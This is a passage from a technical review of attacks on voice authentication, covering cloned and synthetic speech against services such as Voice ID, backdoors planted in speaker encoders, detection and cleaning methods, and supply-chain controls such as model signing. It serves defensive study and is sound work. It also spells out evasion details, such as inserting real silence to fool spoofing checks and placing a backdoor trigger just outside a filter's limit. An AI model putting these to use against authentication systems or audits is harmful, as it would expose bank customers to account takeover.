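Researchers tested Voice ID with 474 synthetic recordings imitating 48 people, made by 13 speech generators and selected by ear for quality. Voice ID accepted 69.2% of them without changes, even though the researchers played them over phone calls. Most spoofing checks accepted only 2% to 4% of them.

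Kassis and Hengartner removed common signs of synthetic speech to fool the spoofing checks. For instance, generated recordings tend to have unnaturally quiet gaps, so the researchers inserted silence from real recordings. After all the changes, the checks accepted between 11.6% and 65.8% of the recordings. Voice ID's acceptance rate fell slightly, to 65.3%, so the changes helped only with the spoofing checks.

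The widely quoted success rate of 99% within six attempts applies to research verifiers. With Voice ID, the rate depended heavily on the spoofing check:

| Spoofing check combined with Voice ID | Three attempts | Six attempts |
|---|---|---|
| LCNN, the hardest to pass | 4.9% | 9.6% |
| WAV2VEC, the newest | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| AASIST | 30.2% | 51.3% |
| SSNet, the easiest to pass | 78.8% | 95.5% |

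Kassis and Hengartner calculated these rates and did not observe them in repeated attempts. They counted how many of the 474 recordings passed both the verifier and the check. They multiplied that share by 0.86, the average success rate on two commercial speech recognisers in a test of only 25 recordings. If the result is p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For WAV2VEC, p is about 3%, which gives a 16.5% chance of at least one success in six attempts. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but an attacker who tries one account six times is imitating the same voice against the same template. If 3% of customers were always vulnerable and the rest never were, an attacker with six attempts would still get into only 3% of accounts. The true rate probably lies between 3% and 16.5%. For SSNet, the same reasoning gives a range of about 40% to 95.5%.

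The attacker doesn't need to know which encoder the verifier uses, because a good imitation of someone's voice should get a high score from any accurate encoder. The attack does reveal a weakness shared by the spoofing checks. All 14 were trained on the same collection of real and synthetic speech, ASVspoof 2019, so they may have learned to rely on the same signs, such as the quiet gaps. The same attack could therefore defeat several services even if each had trained its own check.

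Amazon added a spoofing check to Voice ID after Kassis and Hengartner reported their results. In *VoiceSpoofingRisk*, AWS describes the check's output as a score from 0 to 100. Kassis and Hengartner did not test the check, so their results can't be applied to the later version of Voice ID.

### Cloned voices and a verifier built for the test

More recent cloning tools also defeat speaker verification. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source programs, using 20 minutes of speech from each. They write that the clones bypass "commercial speaker verification systems", but their verifier was an ECAPA-TDNN they trained themselves on VoxCeleb, and they did not test a live service.

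Two of the researchers work at WeBank, a Chinese online bank, but the paper does not say that WeBank uses ECAPA-TDNN.

They set the threshold to accept only 0.01% of impostors, which is a strict setting:

| Cloning program | Recordings accepted | Average cosine with the real speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Bert-VITS2 | 82.7% | 0.679 |
| GPT-SoVITS | 56.2% | 0.598 |
| RVC | 43.1% | 0.558 |

The paper doesn't give the threshold, but the table suggests that it was between about 0.56 and 0.60. The verifier accepted slightly more than half of the GPT-SoVITS recordings and slightly less than half of those from RVC, and the estimate assumes that the scores were spread fairly evenly around their averages. That range is higher than the strict thresholds of 0.45 to 0.51 in the experiments by Hwang and colleagues. Raising the threshold enough to stop most of the Bert-VITS2 clones would also mean rejecting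 many customers, because Hong and colleagues give 0.6 to 0.8 as the typical range for genuine recordings.

A separately tested detector of synthetic speech had an equal error rate of 0.83% when the fake speech came from the same three programs used in its training. The rate rose to 24.84% on 326 recordings that included speech from eight other systems. At the equal-error threshold, the detector would miss about a quarter of the fakes and wrongly flag about a quarter of real callers. The study does not report how many clones would pass both the verifier and the detector, so 82.7% is not the success rate against a service that uses both.

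The detector is also built on a public speech model that many services could share, XLS-R, which was trained on 436,000 hours of audio.

### Voice authentication in 2026

Several of the tested products no longer exist. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* gives 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for the Azure service, on which the *QFA2SR* experiments had their highest success rates. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* (2025) reports that Amazon launched Voice ID in 2021 and stopped accepting new customers on 20 May 2025. Support ended a year later, according to AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer*.

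These closures don't mean that the industry has abandoned voice authentication. Amazon recommended another supplier, Pindrop, to its customers. If many of them followed that advice and Pindrop gave them all the same encoder, they would again share a possible point of failure.

The status of Nuance's product, Gatekeeper, is less clear. CX Today cited an industry expert who said it had not officially been on sale since July 2024, although customers were still buying it and Microsoft had set no end date. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper* says Microsoft has since announced end-of-support dates of December 2025 for the cloud version and June 2026 for the version that runs on customers' own servers. Resemble AI sells a competing product, so its account needs confirmation from Microsoft.

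Microsoft announced a new voice authentication product for callers on 12 August 2026, with general availability from 15 September (*Dynamics 365 Contact Center*, 2026). It works whether the caller speaks to a person or an AI agent. Call centres that use it will depend on Microsoft's choice of encoder, as Nuance's customers did.

It is harder to say which banks still use voice authentication. Kassis and Hengartner name Citibank and First Direct as users, and *QFA2SR* cites customer information from Citi and TD Bank. Both papers date from 2023, before most of these closures, so the banks may since have changed supplier or stopped using voice authentication.

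### Signs of a tampered encoder

None of these commercial tests involved a tampered encoder. The researchers attacked systems that worked as their makers intended, so the results give no evidence of how often tampering happens. In the frauds that Hong and colleagues mention, criminals used cloned voices to deceive people rather than authentication systems, through automated calls imitating public figures and scams against elderly victims.

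A successful backdoor attack on a live service might be hard to recognise. A bank's records would show a high similarity score and an accepted call, much as they would for the real customer or a good voice clone. If the customer later disputed a payment, an investigator who listened to the recording might still conclude that someone had played synthetic speech.

To tell the difference, the investigator would need the original audio, the bank's encoder, and a comparable encoder known to be clean. A recording that scored 0.9 on the bank's encoder and 0.1 on the clean one would be suspicious but not conclusive, since audio crafted to fool one untampered encoder can also fail on another. The evidence for a backdoor would be stronger if the same sound also matched unrelated customers on the bank's encoder, or moved the embeddings of many different voices towards one point. A bank that deleted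 its call audio for privacy reasons could not make these comparisons, and a bank that bought voice authentication as an online service would need the supplier's help.

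## Tests of methods for auditing and cleaning a downloaded model

A bank's options for finding or removing a backdoor in an encoder depend on what it can access. With the training data, it can look for poisoned recordings. With the weights, it can search for a trigger or try to train the backdoor away. If it can only query a running service, it can test suspicious recordings one at a time. *SpeechGuard* (2026) separates offline defences, which work before deployment, from online ones, which examine inputs while the system runs. It also notes a gap in backdoor defences for speech recognition. Much of the evidence below comes from image models.

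### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

An ordinary accuracy test contains no recordings with the trigger, and the attacker trains the model to behave normally on speech without it. The attacker can also run the same public tests before release and publish only a version that passes.

A poisoned model can be more accurate than its clean counterpart. Xiong and colleagues compared clean and poisoned models in six combinations of model and dataset. The largest change in accuracy was an increase from 76.7% to 78.3%, for x-vector on VoxCeleb1.

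Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, measured how little of a backdoor is visible without its trigger. They took 1,024 random images and calculated the average cosine similarity between their embeddings:

| Image encoder | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

On ordinary images the two encoders differ by only 0.02. With the trigger, the backdoored encoder gives almost the same embedding to every image.

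### With the training data: removing recordings near the average

Activation clustering is a common way to look for poisoned data. It runs every training example through a network, groups the examples by the network's internal activity, and looks for a group that stands apart. Guo and colleagues found that it caught all of the poisoned recordings in the earlier clustering attack, which used pure tones that sound nothing like speech. It caught only 28% of MasterKey's poisoned recordings when they made up 15% of the data, and 8% when they made up 2%. MasterKey's trigger is a synthetic voice close to the average of all the speakers, so it sits among the ordinary voices.

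The team's own filter identifies poisoned recordings by that position. It computes an embedding for every recording with a clean encoder, averages the embeddings, and removes any recording whose embedding is within a distance of 0.1 of the average. In a test with 50 poisoned recordings added to 2,500 ordinary ones from 50 speakers, the filter removed all the poisoned recordings and none of the ordinary ones.

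The number of ordinary voices the filter would discard in other systems depends on the encoder. The filter removes recordings whose embeddings are within 0.1 of the average, but the paper describes this as a cosine distance in one place and a straight-line distance in another. For vectors of length 1, the filter would remove recordings whose cosine similarity with the average exceeds 0.90 under the first definition, or 0.995 under the second. With SpeechBrain's encoder, different speakers have a mean cosine similarity of 0.122, so a typical recording's similarity with the average is only about √0.122 = 0.35, and few real voices would come near either limit.

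The filter needs an encoder that the auditor already trusts, because a poisoned one can place many speakers' embeddings close to the trigger's. In the most heavily poisoned GE2E encoder from the MasterKey experiments, the median cosine similarity between the trigger and the enrolled speakers was 0.91. An auditor who unknowingly ran the filter with such an encoder could discard around half of the data at the 0.90 limit.

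The test was also small. A method that wrongly removes about 0.1% of recordings could still make no mistakes in a sample of 2,500, yet it would wrongly remove more than a thousand recordings from VoxCeleb2. That loss would hardly affect training unless the recordings came mostly from one group of speakers, and a test with 50 people could easily miss a type of voice that a few percent of the population have.

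Attackers could probably get around the filter by placing the trigger just outside the 0.90 limit. A trigger's mean cosine with the speakers is proportional to its cosine with their average, so this trigger would keep about 90% of the mean similarity it would have had at the centre. Guo and colleagues did not test this. A simpler additional check would be to look for nearly identical voices filed under many different names. MasterKey places the same synthetic voice in every poisoned speaker's files, so this check should work wherever in the embedding space the attacker puts that voice.

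### With the weights: reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a method developed for classifiers, tries to work out the trigger from the model itself. For each class, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign any input to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut, so the attacker's class should need an unusually small change. The method measures how unusual each class is with an anomaly index:

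index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × median deviation from that median)

Suppose the changes needed for five speakers have sizes 90, 100, 105, 110 and 30. The median is 100, and the median absolute deviation from it is 10. The last speaker's anomaly index is 70 / (1.4826 × 10), or about 4.7. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as suspicious.

Xiong and colleagues ran it on a speaker identification model with their group-delay backdoor. The attacker's target had an index of only 1.71, and several other speakers had similar or higher values. One likely reason is that the method searches for a small added pattern, while their trigger delays some frequencies and adds nothing to the sound.

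An encoder presents a more basic difficulty, because it outputs an embedding and has no classes to check one by one. An auditor could train a classifier on top of the encoder and test that, but Feng and colleagues showed that this is unreliable. They planted a backdoor in an image encoder, with a picture of the digit one as its target, and trained three classifiers on it. Neural Cleanse gave an index of 2.18 for the classifier that recognised digits. For the other two, whose classes did not include the target, the highest indices were 1.23 and 1.49, so the same tampered encoder passed.

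This problem is severe in speaker verification because the people who matter are future customers, and no model the auditor could build would include them as classes. A classifier for the training speakers might expose a click that triggers a match to one of them, but MasterKey has no single target speaker, and FAB pushes an internal layer towards a fixed vector that does not represent any speaker.

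### Searching without classes

DECREE, a method by Feng and colleagues, searches for the smallest pattern that makes an encoder produce nearly identical embeddings for all images. The average cosine similarity between the altered images' embeddings must exceed 0.99. DECREE flags the encoder if this pattern is less than a tenth of the maximum possible size.

The detection method missed three of 333 backdoored image encoders and wrongly flagged two of 111 clean ones. A scan took 15 to 20 seconds. The method also worked with images from outside the encoder's training data, which matters to someone who downloads the weights without the training data.

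The method worked less well against attackers who hid the trigger better. The team trained a backdoor specifically to avoid detection, and it went undetected, though its attack success rate on one task fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. The method can also fail when the trigger covers the whole image or when the attacker adds it only to images that already belong to the target class.

*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) addressed those two cases by using clusters in place of classes. The method runs unlabelled images through the encoder and estimates how many groups the embeddings form. For each group, it reconstructs one trigger that covers as little of the image as possible and another that is as faint as possible. It then applies the anomaly index to both sets of triggers.

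The team tested the method on 600 clean and 600 tampered image encoders and reports that it was 81.33% accurate, detecting 75% of the tampered encoders and wrongly flagging 12% of the clean ones. At those rates, if one downloadable encoder in 100 were tampered with, only about 6% of the flagged encoders would have a backdoor, so a flag would justify a closer look but not a public accusation.

SSL-Cleanse can also repair an encoder. It adds the reconstructed trigger to images half of the time and trains the encoder to embed them as if the trigger were absent. This reduced attack success rates from between 32% and 82% to below 2%, and ordinary accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Scanning took about 20 minutes and cleaning about 7, on two graphics cards. The repair needs a reconstructed trigger, so it can't fix the quarter of tampered encoders that the scan misses. *GhostEncoder* (2023)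 presents a trigger that covers the whole image and states that SSL-Cleanse cannot directly handle it.

Neither team tested speech. SSL-Cleanse's 20-minute scan covered 100 clusters. If each training speaker formed a separate cluster, scanning a speaker encoder trained on the 5,994 speakers in VoxCeleb2 would take about 20 hours at the same speed. That is still reasonable for an encoder that many services share.

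DECREE's search for a pattern that makes all inputs look alike seems well suited to detecting FAB, whose siren has nearly that effect on one layer. Yun and colleagues judged defences made for image and text models unsuitable because they look for a target class, and because image triggers often replace a patch while a siren overlaps the speech. DECREE needs no target class, so only the second objection applies to it, and an auditor could address that by rewriting the search to add a quiet sound.

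Detecting MasterKey would need a different search, for a recording whose embedding lies near the templates of unusually many people. The attacker plays this recording by itself rather than adding sound to someone's speech. Any recording played alone has a single embedding, so there is no collapse to detect.

### Pruning, filtering and retraining

An auditor could also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Pruning deletes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean speech, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. When Xiong and colleagues pruned their poisoned ECAPA-TDNN, they could suppress the backdoor only by removing so many neurons that ordinary accuracy also fell noticeably.

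Yun and colleagues tested pruning on FAB, along with input filtering, which deletes a share of the audio frames before the model processes them. The figures are word error rates in speech recognition, where a lower number is better:

| Share removed | Pruning, clean speech | Pruning, with siren | Filtering, clean speech | Filtering, with siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.4% | 98.4% | 11.4% | 98.1% |
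| 20% | 13.9% | 97.2% | 17.8% | 98.6% |
| 40% | 17.9% | 85.6% | 83.2% | 99.7% |
| 60% | 23.4% | 37.3% | not tested | not tested |

Pruning 60% of the model weakened the backdoor considerably but doubled the errors on clean speech. Filtering made the model useless before it had any effect on the backdoor. Random phase changes and random delay filters did not help against the group-delay trigger either, leaving its success rate on ECAPA-TDNN at 99.66%. Applying the exact inverse of the attacker's filter cut the rate to 0.10%, but a defender would have to know the filter.

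Long fine-tuning was the only one of the three defences that worked against FAB without damaging normal performance, but it took about 13 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Yun and colleagues argue that few tasks other than speech recognition have enough labelled data for it. Speaker verification may be an exception, because VoxCeleb2 is so large, but they did not try the defence on that task. Fine-tuning repairs only the copy that a service trains, so each service would have to repeat the work unless one of them published its repaired version.

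### With only the running system: STEP

Some tests examine each input as it arrives. *DeDe* (2024) is meant for people who have downloaded an image encoder without its training data. It uses a second network, a decoder, to turn each embedding back into an image. If a trigger has moved the embedding to a point the attacker chose, the reconstructed image should not resemble the original.

In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a detector for speech models that needs even less access. It uses only the model's final decision, such as a speaker's name or "accept", and relies on two ways a trigger can behave differently from a real voice.

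STEP first mixes the suspicious recording with other people's speech, using five random recordings at each of three mixing levels, and measures how often the decision changes. Mixing in another voice should often change the decision for an ordinary recording, but a strong trigger may keep producing the decision the attacker wants.

STEP then applies 11 milder distortions, including noise, room echo, low-pass filtering and speed changes. A good model should still recognise a real speaker after these, but a delicate trigger may stop working.

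The mixing gives three rates of change, and the distortions give 11 yes-or-no results. Two small anomaly detectors, trained only on clean recordings, score how unusual each set is. STEP combines the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on clean speech. If the variances were 0.01 and 0.04, the weights would be 0.8 and 0.2. STEP flags the recording if the combined score exceeds a limit chosen to give an acceptable rate of false alarms.

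The main experiment used an x-vector model that identified 251 LibriSpeech speakers, and seven kinds of trigger. STEP had an average area under the curve of 97.92%. This is the probability that a random triggered recording scores as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. The average equal error rate was 4.54%. Three of the triggers show why STEP needs both kinds of test:

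| Trigger | Mixing only | Distortions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 99.84% | 89.52% | 99.97% |
| Emotional tone of voice | 56.61% | 94.37% | 97.65% |
| Echo of a particular room | 58.13% | 94.04% | 95.67% |

STEP did slightly better on an ECAPA-TDNN, with an area under the curve of 98.32%. The team also played three of the triggers through a loudspeaker and recorded them on three phones. STEP detected every recording in which the trigger still worked, although there were only ten recordings for each combination of trigger, task and phone.

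STEP did even better on speaker verification, with an area under the curve of 99.8% and an equal error rate of 1.2%, but this test covered only one attack, the 2020 clustering attack, on one d-vector encoder trained on TIMIT. That attack uses fixed tones, which were among the easiest triggers for STEP to detect in the main experiment.

SCALE-UP, a competing method that checks whether a decision survives changes in volume, did no better than guessing in the main experiment but scored above 98% in the verification test. Wang and colleagues explain that the d-vector software, unlike the other models, did not adjust every recording to the same volume. This is another reason to treat the verification test as weak evidence of how STEP would perform on a modern encoder.

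The team did not test STEP on MasterKey, which could be much harder to detect. MasterKey's trigger is a complete spoken sentence, so mixing it with other speech may change the decision just as it would for a real customer, and the milder distortions may leave the trigger intact. STEP could also mistake a real customer for an attack, because a caller who only just passes the threshold might fail after a little added noise, which is also the sign of a delicate trigger that STEP is designed to detect.

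Each check requires 26 extra runs of the model, which a service can process as a batch. At an equal error rate of 1.2%, a bank that checked 100,000 genuine calls would get about 1,200 false alarms. Wang and colleagues suggest that a trigger that withstands the distortions would tend to stand out when mixed with other speech, but they leave the study of attackers who design triggers to evade STEP to future work.

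### What an audit of a shared encoder would include

No single method above covers all the attacks, so an audit would have to combine several. The following outline draws on these results, but it is not a published procedure, and nobody has tested the whole combination.

An auditor who can get the original file from a trusted source can compare it with the downloaded file to detect any later change to the weights. If the files differ for an innocent reason, such as conversion to another format, the two copies should still produce almost identical embeddings for the same recordings, including recordings with added tones, clicks, sirens and delays. This comparison fails if the original developer trained on poisoned data, because both copies would have the same backdoor. The auditor would then need an encoder trained on different data, and would have to compare similarity scores instead of the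 embeddings themselves, since separately trained encoders arrange their embeddings differently.

A fixed list of test sounds can't be complete, and the possibilities multiply quickly when a trigger combines sounds, as in Yun and colleagues' beep followed by a bark. Testing either sound alone would have missed that trigger, because the tampered model's word error rate was 11.9% with the beep and 14.9% with the bark, close to its normal 11.4%. A library of 100 sounds contains 9,900 ordered pairs. An auditor with the weights should therefore also run a search like DECREE's, looking for quiet sounds that make different voices look alike, both in the final embedding and in the earlier layers.

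To search for recordings that match many speakers, the auditor would enrol a few thousand people who were not in the training data and measure the average cosine similarity between strangers' templates. This could expose the most extreme universal backdoors without knowing the trigger. For example, in the MasterKey experiment where the trigger matched all 921 speakers, strangers' templates must have been unusually close together.

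The auditor would then craft recordings and synthetic voices to match as many templates as possible at realistic thresholds, and do the same on clean encoders of similar design. The clean encoders are needed for comparison because master voices, which match many people's templates, also work on untampered encoders. If matching many templates is much easier on the shared encoder, services have a reason to avoid it, whether or not anyone tampered with it.

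These searches would not find a "ghost", the person whom a tampered model recognises poorly, because the trigger is that person's natural voice. A bank with a watchlist could check for ghosts by comparing how reliably two unrelated encoders recognise each person on the list.

**Checks after fine-tuning.** Services that use the same frozen file can share one audit's results, but each still has to test its own threshold and audio channel. A service that fine-tunes the encoder should repeat the searches on its own version and replay every suspicious sound from the original audit, because fine-tuning removes some backdoors but not others.

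A clean result means little unless the auditors know how often their audit misses a backdoor. They could measure this by planting backdoors in some copies of the encoder and asking colleagues to audit a mix of clean and tampered copies without knowing which are which. This need not take much computing, since Yun and colleagues planted FAB in a single training pass. One existing method needs far more because it trains a detector on 2,048 clean and 2,048 tampered models. Feng and colleagues put the time to make one backdoored image encoder at 48 hours, so making the tampered models alone would take more than 11 years on a single machine. Even a trial with 30 planted backdoors would be informative. If the audit found all of them, its true miss rate for backdoors of that kind would probably be below 10%, but the trial wouldn't show how often the audit misses kinds of trigger that the auditors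 hadn't thought to plant.

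## Controls on supply and system design

An audit result applies only to the exact file the auditors tested, so a service needs to confirm that it is running that file. The service also needs protection from attacks that no audit can prevent, since crafted or cloned speech can fool an encoder that nobody has tampered with.

### Checking that a download is the right file

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. A SHA-256 hash, a common type, is 256 bits long whatever the file's size, and changing one weight in an encoder produces a different code. If a developer records the hash of an audited encoder, the authentication service can refuse to load any other file.

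A model's name does not guarantee that software will download the original file. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a problem it calls Model Namespace Reuse. After a model's owner deletes or transfers it on Hugging Face, someone else may be able to register the old name, and software that fetches the model by name then downloads the new owner's file. Checking the file against a recorded hash of the original would reveal the switch.

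A hash published on the download page gives limited protection, because an attacker who takes over the page can replace both the file and the hash. Digital signatures address this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025) describes this process in Sigstore, an open system for signing software.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard format for signing models. The format lists every file in a package with its hash, and one signature covers the whole list. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's and Google's model-sharing sites have adopted it. However, a signature protects operators only if it is checked, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that operators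 still have to do this manually when they download models to run.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the code and templates packaged with a model, which publishers often leave unsigned. Signing and checking the whole package would stop the attack, but this is rare on open model-sharing sites. For a speaker encoder, the unsigned files might contain the audio-processing settings or the default threshold.

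### Code hidden in a file

Many model files use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object. Loading the file runs those instructions, including any that an attacker has added. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found two pickle files on Hugging Face that gave an attacker remote control of any computer that loaded them. According to CNCF's *nullifAI*, an entry in a catalogue of supply-chain attacks, Hugging Face removed the files within 24 hours of the report. The developers of Picklescan, a scanning tool, then improved its detection of malicious code in damaged pickle files, where such code can still run. Rapid7, another security company, found PyTorch model files on Hugging Face that installed remote-access malware.

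A more elaborate case came in May 2026, when a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) explains that the page told users to run a script, which on Windows installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The page showed about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure HiddenLayer considers almost certainly inflated. A user who checked for a valid OpenAI signature would not have found one.

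Safer formats such as safetensors store the weights as plain data, with a small block of metadata, but the software that reads these files can still be vulnerable. In January 2026, Unit 42 described flaws in three libraries that could allow commands hidden in a model's metadata to run. One of the libraries was NeMo, an NVIDIA toolkit for speech and other models. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw in NeMo, and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks using any of the three libraries' flaws.

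Scanning helps only if developers act on the results. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged. They found references to 3,757 of them (22.1%) in open-source projects, as well as 419 models that developers had fine-tuned from flagged ones. The recurring code patterns they extracted showed no evidence that developers checked a model's origin.

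The malicious files above all attacked the computer through code. Such code could steal a bank's templates or change its threshold while the encoder worked normally. But a backdoor like MasterKey consists only of numbers in the weights, so the safetensors format would store it unchanged and a scanner looking for malicious code would miss it. Although scanners can detect some backdoors that change a network's structure, NIST (2025), in its AI 100-2 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, writes that finding poisoned models requires new approaches.

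### Why a signed encoder can still have a backdoor

A valid signature confirms who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. An attacker can validly sign a backdoored encoder under their own name, and an honest laboratory can validly sign an encoder it unknowingly trained on poisoned speech. In a post about supply-chain risks such as altered weights, Google (2025) writes that signing could prevent most of the compromises it describes, but signing can reveal only changes made after the file is signed.

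In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied a related problem with language models. Developers often run a compressed copy of a model, with its weights rounded to fewer bits, and this copy is usually made by someone other than the person who trained the model. Whoever compresses the model can add a backdoor and sign the copy. To detect this, an outsider would have to repeat the compression and compare hashes. None of the 198 popular repositories in the study recorded everything needed to do so.

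For four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings missing from the model pages and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. A company that compresses a speaker encoder to run on phones could publish those settings with the model so that others could run the same check. An exact match would show only that no one had tampered with the model during compression. It would not reveal a backdoor in the original weights, because both copies would contain it.

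Repeating the training would be a stronger check, but it takes far longer, and NIST notes that randomness in machine learning makes this kind of verification difficult.

Records of a model's components and training data can at least help a service find out whether it is affected when someone discovers a flawed encoder or a poisoned dataset. Liu and Tsai mention CycloneDX ML-BOM, a format for listing a model's components. Maruseac and colleagues plan to add training-data sources to their signature format. NIST also recommends that dataset publishers provide hashes, which would expose recordings replaced after the publisher calculated the hash but not those already poisoned by then.

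### A private, fine-tuned encoder

Each service can adopt the remaining controls on its own. Fine-tuning an encoder and keeping the new weights private helps mainly at login, because attackers can no longer craft recordings using an exact copy. How much this helps is unknown, but the fine-tuned encoder would probably remain vulnerable, since recordings crafted using several encoders often fool even a separately trained one.

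Fine-tuning may also weaken a backdoor planted during training, although some backdoors survive it. It does nothing about recordings swapped at enrolment.

Fine-tuning could raise or lower false rejections, since it made Baidu's encoder more accurate but made a ReDimNet2 checkpoint less accurate on clean speech. A service would also have to remake existing customers' voice templates.

Encoder weights inside a phone app are hard to keep private. Hwang and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the device can inspect the comparison as it runs, and the same access could let the attacker copy the encoder.

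### Requiring two encoders to accept

A service can run two unlike encoders and admit a caller only if both accept. Suppose an attack fools each encoder 40% of the time. If the failures are independent, it fools both 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If the same recordings fool both encoders, the joint rate is 40%, and the second encoder adds no protection. Between these cases, with r as the correlation between the failures, the joint rate is

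0.16 + 0.24r

| Correlation between failures | Attack fools both encoders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 1 | 40% |

The voice-morphing experiment by Pani and colleagues gives a rough idea of how correlated different encoders' failures are. At a false match rate of 0.1%, 60.4% of morphs succeeded on at least one of two encoders and 7.6% succeeded on both, so the individual success rates add up to 68%. If the encoders failed independently, the joint rate would be between 4.6% and 11.6%, depending on how the 68% was divided. The observed 7.6% is consistent with independence. At a false match rate of 1%, independence would give a joint rate between 48.5% and 52.3%, slightly below the observed 52.7%.

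Those morphs were made with a third encoder, so the attacker had not tried to fool the two in the test. An attacker who has copies of both encoders can craft a recording to fool both. Wang and colleagues' recordings worked every time on all three encoders used to make them, so pairing two popular public encoders would provide little protection from this attack. If one encoder were private and separately trained, the recordings' average success rate of 72.6% on an unseen encoder would be a better guide to the remaining risk. The benefit could be much larger against master voices made by altering recordings, which rarely worked on other encoders, and smaller against a good voice clone, which any accurate encoder is likely to accept.

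Using two encoders can protect a voice authentication service against tampering during training, provided they don't share the tampered model or data. Two speaker networks built on the same WavLM download, or two encoders trained on the same poisoned speech, could have the same backdoor. The service should also require each encoder's score to pass, instead of averaging the scores. If a backdoored encoder gives a recording 0.95 and a clean one gives it 0.15, the average is 0.55, which would pass a threshold of 0.5.

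Swapped enrolment files would defeat the arrangement, because both encoders would make templates from the same mixture of voices.

Requiring both encoders to accept a login increases false rejections. If each encoder rejects 3% of genuine logins, the pair rejects between 3% and 6%, or 5.9% if the errors are independent. A cold or a poor phone line would probably affect both encoders, which would keep the total below 5.9%. Lowering the thresholds could restore the original 3%, but it would also make each encoder easier to fool.

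### Hiding scores and limiting attempts

A service that reveals only whether it accepted a caller gives an attacker less information at login. Hwang and colleagues explain that services provide detailed scores so that their business customers can set their own policies, such as asking for more evidence when a score is low. An app that shows only "accepted" or "rejected" may still receive the score in its network traffic, where an attacker can read it.

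Hiding scores doesn't increase false rejections, but it doesn't stop every attack. Hwang and colleagues list an earlier attack that used only the system's final decisions and needed at least 10,000 of them. *QFA2SR* needed no queries before its final attempt, so hiding scores wouldn't have affected it.

Limits on attempts would make long searches impractical. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow a biometric system five consecutive failures, then require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, with a maximum of 50 failures overall. A system with spoofing detection can allow 10 failures before the delays begin and 100 overall.

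The maximum of 50 attempts would be too high for a voice system that reveals scores. An attacker could collect 49 scores and use the fiftieth attempt to impersonate the customer, which is nearly the same as Hwang and colleagues' 50-score attack. The required delays would add only 22.5 minutes. A lockout after five failures would make this attack much less accurate, because the attacker could collect only four scores before the final attempt. For a 512-number embedding, an estimate from four scores has a typical cosine similarity of only √(4/512) = 0.09 with the true embedding, compared with 0.31 for an estimate from 49 scores.

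NIST also recommends disregarding earlier failures once the customer logs in successfully. An attacker could therefore make four attempts a day against a customer who logs in daily and collect 49 scores in less than two weeks.

Each service counts only the failed attempts it receives. If a victim has accounts at ten services that use the same encoder and reveal scores, five attempts at each would give an attacker 50 scores. The templates would differ, but two templates of the same person are usually close together, so the scores would measure similarity to nearby points in the embedding space. None of these experiments tested such an attack. Per-account limits also don't stop someone from playing one master voice once to each of thousands of accounts.

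A strict limit on failed attempts should rarely lock out a genuine customer by chance. With a 5% false rejection rate and independent errors, the chance of five rejections in a row is about 1 in 3.2 million. However, a customer who has lost their voice could easily fail five times, and an attacker could lock a customer out by failing on purpose.

### Detecting spoofed speech

A spoofing detector mainly protects logins from replayed and synthetic speech. NIST's target is for a biometric system to accept fewer than 7% of such attacks in testing. Kassis and Hengartner's figures imply that attacks on Voice ID succeed on about 3% of attempts when the system is combined with the WAV2VEC detector, 11% with AASIST and 40% with SSNet. Only the rate with WAV2VEC is below the target. Even at that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be up to 26% if the outcomes were independent.

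Kamel and colleagues warn that voice generators are increasingly outpacing synthetic-speech detectors, and that attackers now design audio to fool the verifier and the detector together. A detector also gives little protection against a backdoor that responds to the attacker's natural voice, as in Zhao and colleagues' attack, because the speech is real. At enrolment, a detector can catch cloned recordings but will usually miss recordings of another person's real voice.

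The Void detector wrongly flagged about a fifth of genuine speech, and the detector tested by Hong and colleagues would flag about a quarter in its harder test. A service that rejected every flagged caller would turn away far more customers than the speaker encoder does. It could instead ask flagged callers for another form of identification.

### Protecting enrolment

A service can keep an attacker from swapping recordings by enrolling customers in a branch, or in an app after they have proved their identity in another way. When biometrics are compared on a central server, NIST requires the service to authenticate the customer's device before capturing a sample and to use a protected connection. The same precautions at enrolment would block the interception in the Vanderbilt experiment, but not the ultrasound attack, in which the unwanted sound enters through the customer's own microphone.

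A service can also check, as Guardian does, that all enrolment recordings come from one person. False alarms may require new customers to record their phrases again, but they don't affect later logins. This check can't detect a tampered encoder or stop a cloned voice played at login.

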